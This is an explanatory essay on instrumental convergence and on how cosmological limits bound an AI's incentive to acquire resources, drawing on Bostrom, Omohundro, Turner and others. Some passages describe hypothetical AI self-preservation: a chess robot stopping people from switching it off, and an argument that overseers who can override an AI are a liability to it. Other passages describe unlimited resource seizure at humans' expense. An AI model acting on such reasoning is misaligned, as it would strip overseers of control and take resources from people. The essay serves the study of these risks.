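# How Physical Limits on Reachable Resources Shape an AI's Drive to Expand

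## What is the argument that an AI would expand without limit?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims would use some of the same means to achieve them. A machine that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips would both do better with more computers, energy and raw material. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI argue from this that a capable enough AI would, almost regardless of its goal, have reason to gather matter and energy far beyond anything its makers intended, first on Earth and then across space. The strength of that reason depends on the AI's goal and also on physics, such as how far a spacecraft can travel and how long the universe will contain usable energy.

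### Goals, means and the chess robot

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a further goal. For example, a person who hates going to the dentist still has a reason to go if they want healthy teeth. Saying that a machine "wants" an outcome means only that it picks its actions by how well they would bring about that outcome.

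The best-known early statement of this argument is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. The robot can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to get more, and its goal gives it no reason not to take that power from other people. Omohundro said that an agent can do better at almost any goal with more space, time, free energy and matter. Omohundro (2013) extended the argument to outer space in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Most resources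 are there, so such systems would have a reason to explore it, and to do so quickly, because whoever arrives first can use the resources for longer and keep others away from them.

This argument assumes that the machine maximizes *expected utility*. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, calculates the probability-weighted average for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that anything else wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a machine that can rewrite itself would want to remove such flaws. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same model but is sceptical of this kind of defence. This doubt weakens the argument for expansion only slightly, because an agent needn't be perfectly coherent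 to notice that more energy would help.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the drives into a general thesis. Some things would make an agent's success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", he argued, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will settle on modest or kind aims. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filling in a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

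### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom's case for expansion answers a natural objection. People pile up wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and friends. A superintelligence, meaning an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, might have no society to impress. Perhaps it would be content with enough hardware to run its own mind, plus some virtual reality. Bostrom thinks there is no good ground for expecting this. His reply has four steps, and each leans on a premise about the physical world:

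1. With mature technology, an agent can turn generic matter and energy to almost any purpose, so it can always find some use for more. (Matter has to be *convertible*.)
2. Self-replicating probes make expansion a one-off expense: the agent pays for the first probe, and the probes build the rest. (*Travel* has to be cheap.)
3. At so low a price, even small gains justify expanding. (The *usable energy* out there has to last long enough for the gains to arrive.)
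4. The process therefore goes on until the expansion of the universe puts everything further away out of reach. (There has to be a *finite horizon*.)

Bostrom calls the result "unlimited resource acquisition". Cosmology does eventually limit the agent's expansion, but nothing in its goal would stop it sooner. The same conclusion still appears in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The companion describes a superintelligence that would aim to "claim all of the stars as resources".

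### Convertible matter and cheap probes

An asteroid is useful to a chess robot only if the robot can turn it into a chess computer or something that protects one. Bostrom supposes that technology will eventually make such conversions possible in general. A superintelligence could then use extra matter and energy to run its mind faster or for longer, or to build backup systems, defences, or whole simulated civilizations. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up far more than one planet. He grants that an agent without the technology may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort.

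Some resources are also easier to convert than others. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that most matter in the cosmos is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be useless.

The claim about cost rests on the older idea of a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, which is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) traces the self-replicating machine to John von Neumann's writings, published posthumously in 1966. If each probe builds two more, forty rounds of copying yield about a trillion probes, more than the number of stars in the Milky Way, but whoever launched the first has paid for only that one. Astronomers have argued repeatedly since the 1960s that a wave of such probes could fill the Galaxy in far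 less time than it has existed.

Nobody has built such a probe, and if probes need so few resources and travel so fast, we have to explain why we see none from other civilizations. Perhaps no other civilization arose to launch them, or perhaps they are harder to build than they sound. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilizations build machines that hunt other people's probes, which would make expansion possible but unsafe. The absence of probes is therefore weak evidence against easy interstellar travel, and how weak depends on how common one thinks other civilizations are.

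The third step assumes that launching a probe takes few resources, and compares their value with what the probe would gain. Suppose the first probe uses a billionth of what the agent already has. Launching it is worthwhile if everything its descendants collect would improve the outcome by more than that billionth would have at home. For a *linear goal*, one for which twice the resources is always worth twice as much, the gain is far larger. Bostrom designed the step to apply also to agents with a *bounded goal*, one whose value has a ceiling, so that extra resources eventually add almost nothing. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet, or that wants exactly 32 paperclips, could find some use for more resources, provided that nothing better competes for its effort.

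### Where the expansion would stop

No object or signal can travel faster than light. In a universe of fixed size, an agent willing to wait could still reach any place eventually.

But the universe is expanding. Ord compares galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. The marks draw apart without moving along the band, and a mark three times as far away recedes three times as fast. Gravity will keep the Milky Way together with its few dozen neighbours in the Local Group, but everything beyond the group is receding.

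An ant walking along the band towards a distant mark will always arrive if the band lengthens at a steady pace, though it may take a very long time. But if the stretching keeps speeding up, the ant will never reach some marks. In the *standard cosmological model* (ΛCDM), the universe stretches in this second way, because dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space at a constant density, makes the expansion accelerate forever. Distances between galaxy groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

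The resulting boundary is the cosmic *event horizon*, the distance beyond which nothing sent from here now can ever arrive. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything inside it the *affectable universe*, a region of roughly 20 billion galaxies. Telescopes already show a great many galaxies outside this region, so an agent could see far more galaxies than it could ever reach.

Bostrom imagines a sphere of machinery centred on the home planet and growing at some fraction of the speed of light. Its intake of resources would be uneven at first, with a burst at each new solar system and a long gap before the next galaxy. Over distances large enough for galaxies to be evenly spread, intake would rise roughly with the square of the time since launch. It would then decline, reaching zero as the last reachable regions moved out of reach. This eventual fall to zero depends on the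 universe's expansion accelerating. Ord says that ΛCDM "is not settled science", and that a universe without accelerating expansion would need a new analysis.

### Energy that lasts, and agents that wait

A probe that reaches a galaxy needs *free energy* to run on, meaning energy that can still do useful work, unlike heat at the temperature of its surroundings. A hot star in cold space is a large source of free energy, but an engine inside a room at one even temperature can't get any work from the room's heat, however warm the room is. Every irreversible process consumes free energy, as the astronomer Chas Egan notes in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010), and increases the universe's entropy, roughly a measure of how evenly its energy has spread out. When entropy reaches its maximum, no free energy is left and all such processes stop, a state called *heat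 death*.

Heat death is a long way off. Egan cites an estimate that the entropy of the observable universe is about 10¹⁰² in units of Boltzmann's constant, against a possible maximum of about 10¹²³. The astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin, in *A Dying Universe*, found that natural processes would keep supplying energy until the universe is around 10¹⁰⁰ years old. They wrote in 1997, just before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and left open whether the supply must eventually end for good. Constant dark energy makes the outlook worse. Heat death can then be defined as the point where entropy reaches its maximum inside the event horizon, and *Entropy and Eschatology* accepts that heat death in this sense is inescapable.

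Bostrom doesn't discuss heat death, but his argument requires only that energy outlast the journey. Ord estimates that fast probes would reach nearly all the galaxies they could ever reach while stars were still burning. Whether energy lasts forever matters more for an agent that could use endless time, such as one that wants to keep calculating the digits of pi.

The wait also raises the question of how much the agent values later results. Many people, and most economic models, count later results for less than earlier ones. A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which the value shrinks, and it compounds. At one per cent a year, a result a thousand years away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same result today, and a galaxy that the agent's probes will reach in a billion years counts for practically nothing. However, Bostrom argues in a footnote that discounting alone would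 not stop an expansion already under way, because it shrinks the value of the resources used for later probes along with the value of what those probes yield.

### From a reason to a prediction

Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than the phrase "almost any goal" suggests. It applies to a *singleton*, a superintelligence with no serious rivals. If there are rivals of similar power, a latecomer may find everything already taken. An agent that merely suspects there are others has strategic concerns that Bostrom says we do not fully understand. He adds that an agent that thinks it may be living in a simulation could have different reasons for acting.

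Other philosophers doubt that we can infer what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. The objection is strongest on Earth, where the matter and energy already have owners, and weaker in an empty galaxy, where an agent with ordinary scruples could take resources without harming anyone.

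Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion. He models ignorance of an agent's goals as a random draw in which every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent ranks highest, and calls a means convergent if the agent would favour it on most draws. Power is convergent by this definition. But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options, so in many situations an observer can't use the fact that power is useful to predict which option the agent will take. Prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A lone superintelligence with billions of unclaimed galaxies and probes that take few resources to build is about as close to that case as any agent could come.

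## Which goals call for more resources, and when do they stop?

Physics limits how much an agent could ever gather, but the agent's goal determines whether it has reason to gather that much. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants exactly 32 could both reach something like 10²¹ stars. If the true number turned out to be ten times larger, that would matter enormously to the first AI and hardly at all to the second.

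### A sure share or a gamble

The difference shows when an agent must choose between a guaranteed share f of all reachable resources and a gamble that wins everything with probability p and nothing otherwise.

Suppose an agent has a linear goal and having everything is worth 1. A guaranteed share f is then worth f, and a gamble with probability p of winning everything is worth p, so the agent gambles whenever p is greater than f. A single star is a share of 10⁻²¹, so the agent would give up a guaranteed star for a one-in-a-billion chance of everything, or even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance. If it already held half of everything, it would risk that half for a 51 per cent chance of having it all.

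An agent with a bounded goal chooses differently. For example, it might value an amount of resources R at v(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k), where k sets how quickly the value approaches its ceiling of 1. If the agent is sure of 5k, its value is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 0.993. It would refuse to trade this for a 99 per cent chance of everything and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, because that gamble is worth at most 0.99 however many stars the universe contains.

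At 99.9 per cent, though, it would accept. All that this agent could still gain is e^(−R/k), which is also the largest risk of losing everything that it would run to get the rest:

| Resources already held | Value, out of a possible 1 | Largest acceptable risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.632 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 2k | 0.865 | 1 in 7.4 |
| 5k | 0.993 | 1 in 148 |
| 10k | 0.99995 | 1 in 22,000 |
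| 20k | 0.999999998 | 1 in 485 million |

These figures assume that the reachable universe holds far more than 20k. If k is instead ten times the reachable universe, the agent never gets near its ceiling and behaves almost like a linear agent. It would risk half the universe for a chance of just over 51 per cent of winning all of it. So we can predict little from the fact that a goal is bounded unless we also know how its ceiling compares with the resources that are physically reachable.

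### Thirty-two paperclips and one home planet

Bostrom argues that an AI with a modest goal would still keep acquiring resources if it faced "no relevant cost". For example, an AI that has met its goal of making 32 paperclips can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. It can then repeat the tests. Each batch achieves less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility will keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, until some other action has a higher expected utility.

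Whether the agent ever stops testing depends on that condition. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded, and each round of tests removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. If the tests cost nothing, it never stops. If each round costs a billionth of the value of success, it stops after seven rounds, because the eighth would gain slightly less than it costs. Making each round a thousand times less costly adds only three more rounds. Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to keep falling, so suppose the cost starts at a billionth and halves every round. The agent still stops after ten. It continues forever only if the cost is zero or shrinks at least as fast as the gains do.

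It is also unclear whether so small a gain counts as serving the goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The hundredth round of tests promotes the goal of having 32 paperclips if any rise in probability is enough, but it might not on a more demanding account.

An agent that cares only about 32 paperclips doesn't mind burning energy, so the main thing that would deter it from expanding is risk to the clips. Launching a self-replicating probe could endanger them, because copying errors might turn the probe's descendants into rivals, or the launch might provoke somebody to interfere. If the agent puts that danger at one in a million and its remaining doubt about the clips at one in a billion, it does better not to launch. In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons why even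 a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, discount the future steeply, have bound itself by a commitment, or fear for its own stability. Self-replicating probes seem like an obvious case for that last fear.

But staying at home isn't safe either if other agents or natural disasters could reach the paperclips. An agent close to its ceiling has little left to gain except protection against such losses, and the need for that protection is the best argument for expecting it to expand.

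The argument applies most clearly to a *local goal*, one that concerns only a particular place. Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet could use the resources of the cosmos to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. The value of those defences depends far more on how many hostile neighbours the agent is likely to have than on the number of stars. If the agent sees a 5 per cent chance of losing the planet without the defences and a 1 per cent chance with them, it would accept a risk of up to about 4 per cent that building them destroys the planet. If it believes that the space around it is empty, the defences are worth almost nothing.

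All of this assumes a maximizer. A designer could instead build an agent that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 99 per cent chance of delivering 32 paperclips. This agent would have no reason to keep testing, but it could still accept a plan that involved a great many galaxies.

### Taking from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical counterpart to the home-planet agent. Its model universe is divided into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one, which may change the region's condition and may use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to the final condition of each region and follows the strategy that gives the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if every possible condition of that region has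 the same value for it, in which case it acts there only to serve its goals in other regions.

Their central concept is the "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that may need resources to get started but never permanently uses them up, and that produces something new. Solar panels are their example, since building them takes energy but the panels later generate at least that much. Suppose an agent is indifferent to some region and its strategy gains nothing from it. If a cheap lunch is available there and needs only resources that the strategy leaves idle, the agent can add it and end up at least as well off, because its utility doesn't depend on what happens to that region and it still has everything it needs elsewhere. The agent ends up strictly better off if its best possible strategy includes an action that it can't take without the extra resources.

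Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent of this kind takes resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. They use this to argue against the hope that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space has plenty for everyone. In their model, abundance elsewhere doesn't protect a region. The agent trades with others only while trade gains it more than taking their resources would. It may interfere in the region where humans live even if it places some value on that region.

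They say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the model, extra resources never do harm, and the agent knows exactly what each action will do, so the one-in-a-million accident that kept the paperclip maker at home can't happen. Only the final outcome counts, so delay does no harm. A probe launch is a "cheap lunch" only if it returns at least the resources it uses and endangers nothing the agent values, which restates Bostrom's premise that travel takes few resources.

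Thorstad (2024) objects on different grounds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He thinks the model describes how an agent trades some values off against others, which is a familiar subject, and adds little to the case that agents with many different goals would seek power. Like his point about robbing a bank, this objection has less force in a lifeless galaxy, where indifference is a natural assumption.

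### When more options change nothing

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that new options cannot worsen the best result an agent can attain if the old options keep their value and there is no extra cost, because the agent can always ignore the new ones. But the best result need not improve. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips and was already completely certain of having them would gain nothing from another galaxy, though this doesn't settle whether it would take the galaxy anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki add that acquiring resources rarely just adds options, since it takes time, changes the environment and can provoke a response.

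Tarsney shows that if a new set of options includes the old one, some possible agents gain and the rest break even. That is enough to make power a convergent goal when agents' goals are drawn at random, as he assumes. If the new set also lets an agent improve its odds of getting whatever it wants, almost every possible agent strictly gains. Such an agent will give something up, or take a small risk, to get the larger set. Energy and computing power would qualify if they improved an agent's chances at everything, though Tarsney admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

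His reason for thinking that no measure of power can rank every pair of options is also relevant to bounded and linear goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is perfectly satisfied by three of the outcomes prefers the first, because ruling out the bad one guarantees success. An agent that finds only one outcome any good prefers the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3.

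An agent with bounded utility that is already near its maximum resembles the agent that is easy to please, and it wants power mostly to prevent disasters. An agent whose utility is linear in resources, and which has one planet when it could gain a universe, resembles the agent that is hard to please. Both have reason to want some form of power, but predicting only that each "seeks power" would hide the difference between defending what an agent has and expanding to get more.

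### Counting shuffled goals

The best-known theorems in this area come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues. To see how they work, suppose an agent can either shut itself down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room containing two states and settle in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and a state inside the room gets it in the other four, so most assignments favour the room.

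Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Suppose the paths open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the paths open from another. Then, for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the state with more paths as favour the other. They conjecture from this that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

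Thorstad objects that the conjecture goes well beyond the theorem, since avoiding shutdown and keeping options open are not the same as gathering resources. He also offers a counterexample, Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more paths than the room, so by the same reasoning most shuffles favour going in. If we accept that, the danger has an easy fix. We could reply that a sensible agent would treat all that sheep-counting as much the same thing, but then we have given up counting states.

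A large universe raises the same difficulty. Counting states would favour expansion simply because the universe has vastly more possible states than a single planet, but the extra states matter only to an agent whose goal distinguishes between them. A billion more stars would mean more paperclips for a linear paperclip maker, but they may make no difference to an agent that already has what it wants.

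Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values can produce a possible agent without showing that the original could easily have been that agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two outcomes describes a possible person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Similarly, an AI's goals come from training, not shuffling. This is a good reason not to infer that what is true of most possible goals is true of most AIs that people would build, but it isn't evidence that training produces goals with a ceiling.

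### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, called Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. Like Thorstad, Gallow doesn't assume that an agent will pursue whatever would help it, but Gallow's reason is that the pursuit may not be worth the time and effort. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various goals, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail.

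Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a superintelligence like Sia would face only minor drawbacks in whatever she does is already assuming something about her desires. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational, because it would keep you waiting. Deadlines have a similar effect, and physics strictly limits what an agent can reach before they pass. A task due next year can't draw on any star except the Sun, since the next nearest is more than four light-years away.

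Gallow then draws Sia's desires at random, assigning an independent score to each complete way the world could be. For every set of desires that makes expansion the better of two choices, the draw is equally likely to produce an opposite set that makes it the worse one. Gallow finds no better than even odds that Sia would favour acquiring resources, and the same goes for survival, self-improvement and new technology.

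Sia still has three biases: she leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later. The first bias arises because a gamble over many outcomes averages good ones with bad ones, so its value is middling, while a single certain outcome is more often the best option (and more often the worst). It is hard to tell whether these biases would favour a billion-year expansion, which would give an agent many later choices but also expose it to a long series of accidents.

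The result depends heavily on how Gallow draws the desires. When every possible world gets an independent score, a world with two million paperclips is as likely to rank below a world with one million as above it. Goals for which more of something is always better are therefore vanishingly unlikely to be drawn. But people often build machines to produce more of something, such as parcels delivered or theorems proved. Gallow accepts random desires only for the sake of argument, and grants that training an AI for a task might well make it want to do that task. The paper argues convincingly that we can't predict an agent will expand merely because we don't know its goals, but it leaves open what to expect from goals that involve quantities.

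Gallow objects that power is only trivially useful if we define it as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, since birthday candles would be useful in that sense too if they required no sacrifice. Tarsney responds by defining power without reference to what the agent wants, and notes that his results cover survival and information as special cases. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that humans who can override an AI are a liability for it whatever its goal, and uses the research on convergence only as supporting evidence. It adds that Gallow still finds a bias towards preserving desires and keeping choices open. The paper's argument, if right, gives an AI a reason to escape human control, but no separate reason to want galaxies.

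*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as holding only under some conditions. According to the paper, Gallow and other critics "change the empirical burden" without removing the safety concern. The study tests for convergent reasoning directly, by having a second model score a language model's written answers on six tasks based on the classic drives. Such scores can show how a present-day model reasons in text, but they fall far short of showing what a superintelligence would do with more stars than it needs.

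### How far an agent with several goals would go

Thorstad's question of how far an agent would go matters most for agents that care about several things. He points out that showing an AI is slightly misaligned does not show that it would cause a catastrophe, since an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that what it could feasibly achieve there outweighs that loss. Thorstad calls the second condition "rapid swamping".

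He sees little reason to expect training to produce anything so extreme. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that current models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real power, because an agent might give the right answer in conversation and still not act on it.

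Swamping also depends on physics, because its definition refers to what an AI can "feasibly achieve". For example, an AI might mainly value human welfare, up to a maximum of 1, but also place a value of one trillionth on each star's worth of paperclips. On Earth, the paperclips are worth too little to affect what it does. Across 10²¹ stars, they are worth a billion, compared with at most 1 for human welfare. With that many stars, any linear component worth more than 10⁻²¹ per star eventually outweighs the rest of the goal, and a preference that faint would be very hard to detect in testing.

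The AI wouldn't necessarily turn on people, since it could make its paperclips from stars that nobody is using. The problem arises if people try to prevent the launch or want the stars for themselves. A ceiling on human welfare then works against them, because it limits how much weight they can have in the AI's calculation. A ceiling on the paperclips as well would remove the problem, and so would a rule that the AI won't break for any amount of gain.

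### Goals that oppose expansion

Some goals give an AI reason not to expand. Gallow proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each, so infinitely many favour staying at home over expanding. Bostrom also allows that an agent's final values could require it to abstain from certain technologies. An AI might value untouched nature, want to keep its activities within the solar system, or want to use as few resources as possible.

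Nobody knows how often real training would produce goals like these. Thorstad objects in his 2024 paper that theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, even though we want to know what those people's choices will lead to. Designers worried about expansion could aim for an AI that doesn't want to expand.

People who want an AI to leave the universe alone would have to describe that goal carefully. An AI whose goal is not to disturb other planets has a reason to stay away from them, but one whose goal is for as many planets as possible to remain undisturbed has a reason to protect them from everyone else, and may need to travel to do it. A goal of conserving resources could also lead to expansion. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, so an agent trying to prevent waste might cross the galaxy to put them out. An agent that wants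 to keep billions of galaxies wild, and expects other civilizations to send probes, may decide that it needs its own probes in every one of them.

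## How much of the universe can be reached, and how much can be brought back?

A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach almost any galaxy inside the event horizon, but from most of them it could never send anything back. The amount of matter an agent has reason to expand towards therefore depends on where its goal requires the results to be. The figures here assume the standard cosmological model; a different expansion history would move the horizon or remove it.

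### How far light can still travel

Ord calculates the radius of the affectable universe from the *scale factor* a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between galaxy groups have doubled. In a short time dt, light crosses a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. Once space has doubled, that stretch is only half as long on a map drawn to today's scale, so on the map light advances by c dt/a(t). Adding up every step from now on gives the radius:

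R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity

Astronomers call distances on this map *comoving* distances. They are convenient because distant galaxies stay almost fixed on the map while space expands. All distances to galaxies in this section are comoving.

The total distance light can cover, measured at today's scale, is finite only if the scale factor a(t) grows fast enough. Suppose distances double every 12 billion years, as they eventually will. Light then covers half as much of this distance in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, and the total never exceeds 17.3 billion light years. The true figure is slightly smaller because space is still expanding a little faster than that.

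To get the true figure, we need the expansion rate at every future size. Matter thins out as space grows and dark energy doesn't, so with Ord's values (30.8 per cent matter, 69.2 per cent dark energy) the rate is proportional to √(0.308/a³ + 0.692). The current rate is 1 part in 14.4 billion per year. Writing u for 1/a turns the radius into a sum that anyone can check with a spreadsheet:

R = 14.4 billion light years × ∫ du / √(0.692 + 0.308u³), from 0 to 1

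The integral comes to about 1.146, so the affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the affectable part is (16.5/46.4)³ of its volume, or less than 5 per cent.

Some galaxies within reach are already receding faster than light, as is everything more than 14.4 billion light years away. Light sent toward such a galaxy is also carried along by the expansion of the space behind it, and sometimes catches up. Ord notes that even some astronomers wrongly treat 14.4 billion light years as the limit of what we could affect.

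The affectable radius is shrinking, and about three galaxies a year currently move out of reach. In about 150 billion years the radius will be only 6.3 million light years, measured in today's distances, and from then on nothing leaving the Local Group will be able to reach even the neighbouring groups.

### Six hours of sunlight

Bostrom's argument depends on travel taking few resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send a self-replicating probe to every reachable galaxy, using machines that nobody has built but known physics appears to allow.

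Their plan begins by taking Mercury apart. One square kilometre of solar panels on its surface powers mining machines, which throw material into orbit around the Sun. Factories there turn it into more solar collectors, which power more mining. Even if each batch of collectors takes five years to start working, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of independent collectors that captures most of the Sun's light.

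Electromagnetic guns then fire the probes, so a probe needs no fuel to get up to speed. It does need fuel to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg give the part that builds copies of itself a mass of 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn of about one gram can already build a large structure that makes more acorns. Braking those 30 grams from 80 per cent of light speed takes a fusion rocket with a launch mass of nearly 14 tonnes. With a fission rocket, it would take 32 million tonnes. They therefore match each speed to an engine that can handle it:

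| Launch speed | Probe | Probes per galaxy | Reach, billion light years | Galaxies reached | Launch time, using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | 35 tonnes, fission | 2 | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light | 15 tonnes, fusion | 2 | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light | 5 kg, antimatter | 40 | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The result holds even if the mass estimate is far off. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes, as in a conservative design from 1980, the slowest of these launches would use 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little compared with the billions of years a star shines.

 

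Dust is a more serious problem, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of a grenade. They estimate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and round this up to 40. But the number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. By their formula, ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to more than 700 trillion, although the number needed to reach nearby galaxies would hardly change. So a lack of energy is unlikely to stop an expansion, and it would be harder to build a machine that still works after billions of years in space.

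### Why slow probes fall so far behind

Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a probe at half the speed of light might be expected to open up an eighth of the volume that light can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures are much worse than that. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, gives the reach of light for nearly the same cosmological values, which works out at about 15.5 billion light years. Measured against that, their 50 per cent probes open up less than 2 per cent of the volume:

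| Launch speed | Share of light's volume if the probe keeps its speed | Share if it coasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% of light | 51% | 12% |
| 99% of light | 97% | 64% |

The difference arises because a coasting probe slows down. Heyl shows that its momentum relative to the galaxies around it falls in proportion to the expansion of space, halving when distances double. By then, a probe launched at 50 per cent of light speed has slowed to about 28 per cent. One launched at 99 per cent still moves at 96 per cent, because near the speed of light a large loss of momentum reduces speed very little.

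An agent can avoid the loss by stopping along the way and relaunching. Ord's simpler rule describes this kind of travel. A craft moving at a fixed fraction of light speed reaches that fraction of the distance light could, so at 10 per cent of light speed it can reach a thousandth of the volume. But every stop may require a new generation of probes, and something could go wrong with each one.

Estimates of the number of galaxies also depend on which galaxies are counted and where the horizon is placed. Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe. Ord uses a later estimate with more than twice as many galaxies per unit of volume, and a slightly larger horizon. Galaxies also merge, so the count depends on the date, and a survey that finds many faint ones raises the total while lowering the average size. Mass is a better measure for an agent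 that wants raw material. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that 2.3 × 10⁵² kilograms can be reached at 99 per cent of light speed, of which stars make up less than 1 per cent.

### The halfway line

The limit of 16.5 billion light years covers both a probe's outward journey and its signal home. Even at the speed of light, the probe can go no further than half that distance, about 8.2 billion light years, if anyone at home is ever to hear from it. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, or around 2 billion galaxies by Ord's estimate.

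Heyl expresses the same limit in terms of redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to us. A traveller could visit galaxies seen today at a redshift of up to 1.7 on a one-way trip, but only up to 0.65 on a round trip. At a constant acceleration equal to that of Earth's gravity, a round trip to 90 per cent of the maximum distance would take about a century for the traveller and some 36 billion years at home.

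Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, extends this to slower expansion and longer conversations. He treats R as a budget. A probe that travels a distance D at a fraction v of light speed uses up D/v of it, because that is how far light could have gone in the meantime. Each later signal between the colony and home uses up another D. If n signals exactly exhaust the budget, then D/v + nD = R, so

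D = vR / (1 + vn)

Setting n to 1 gives the furthest colony that can report home, and setting it to 2 gives the furthest that can report and receive a reply. As shares of the whole affectable universe, the volumes are:

| Expansion speed | Settled | Can report home | Can report and get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of light | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% of light | 12.5% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 80% of light | 51% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
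| Almost 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 3.7% |

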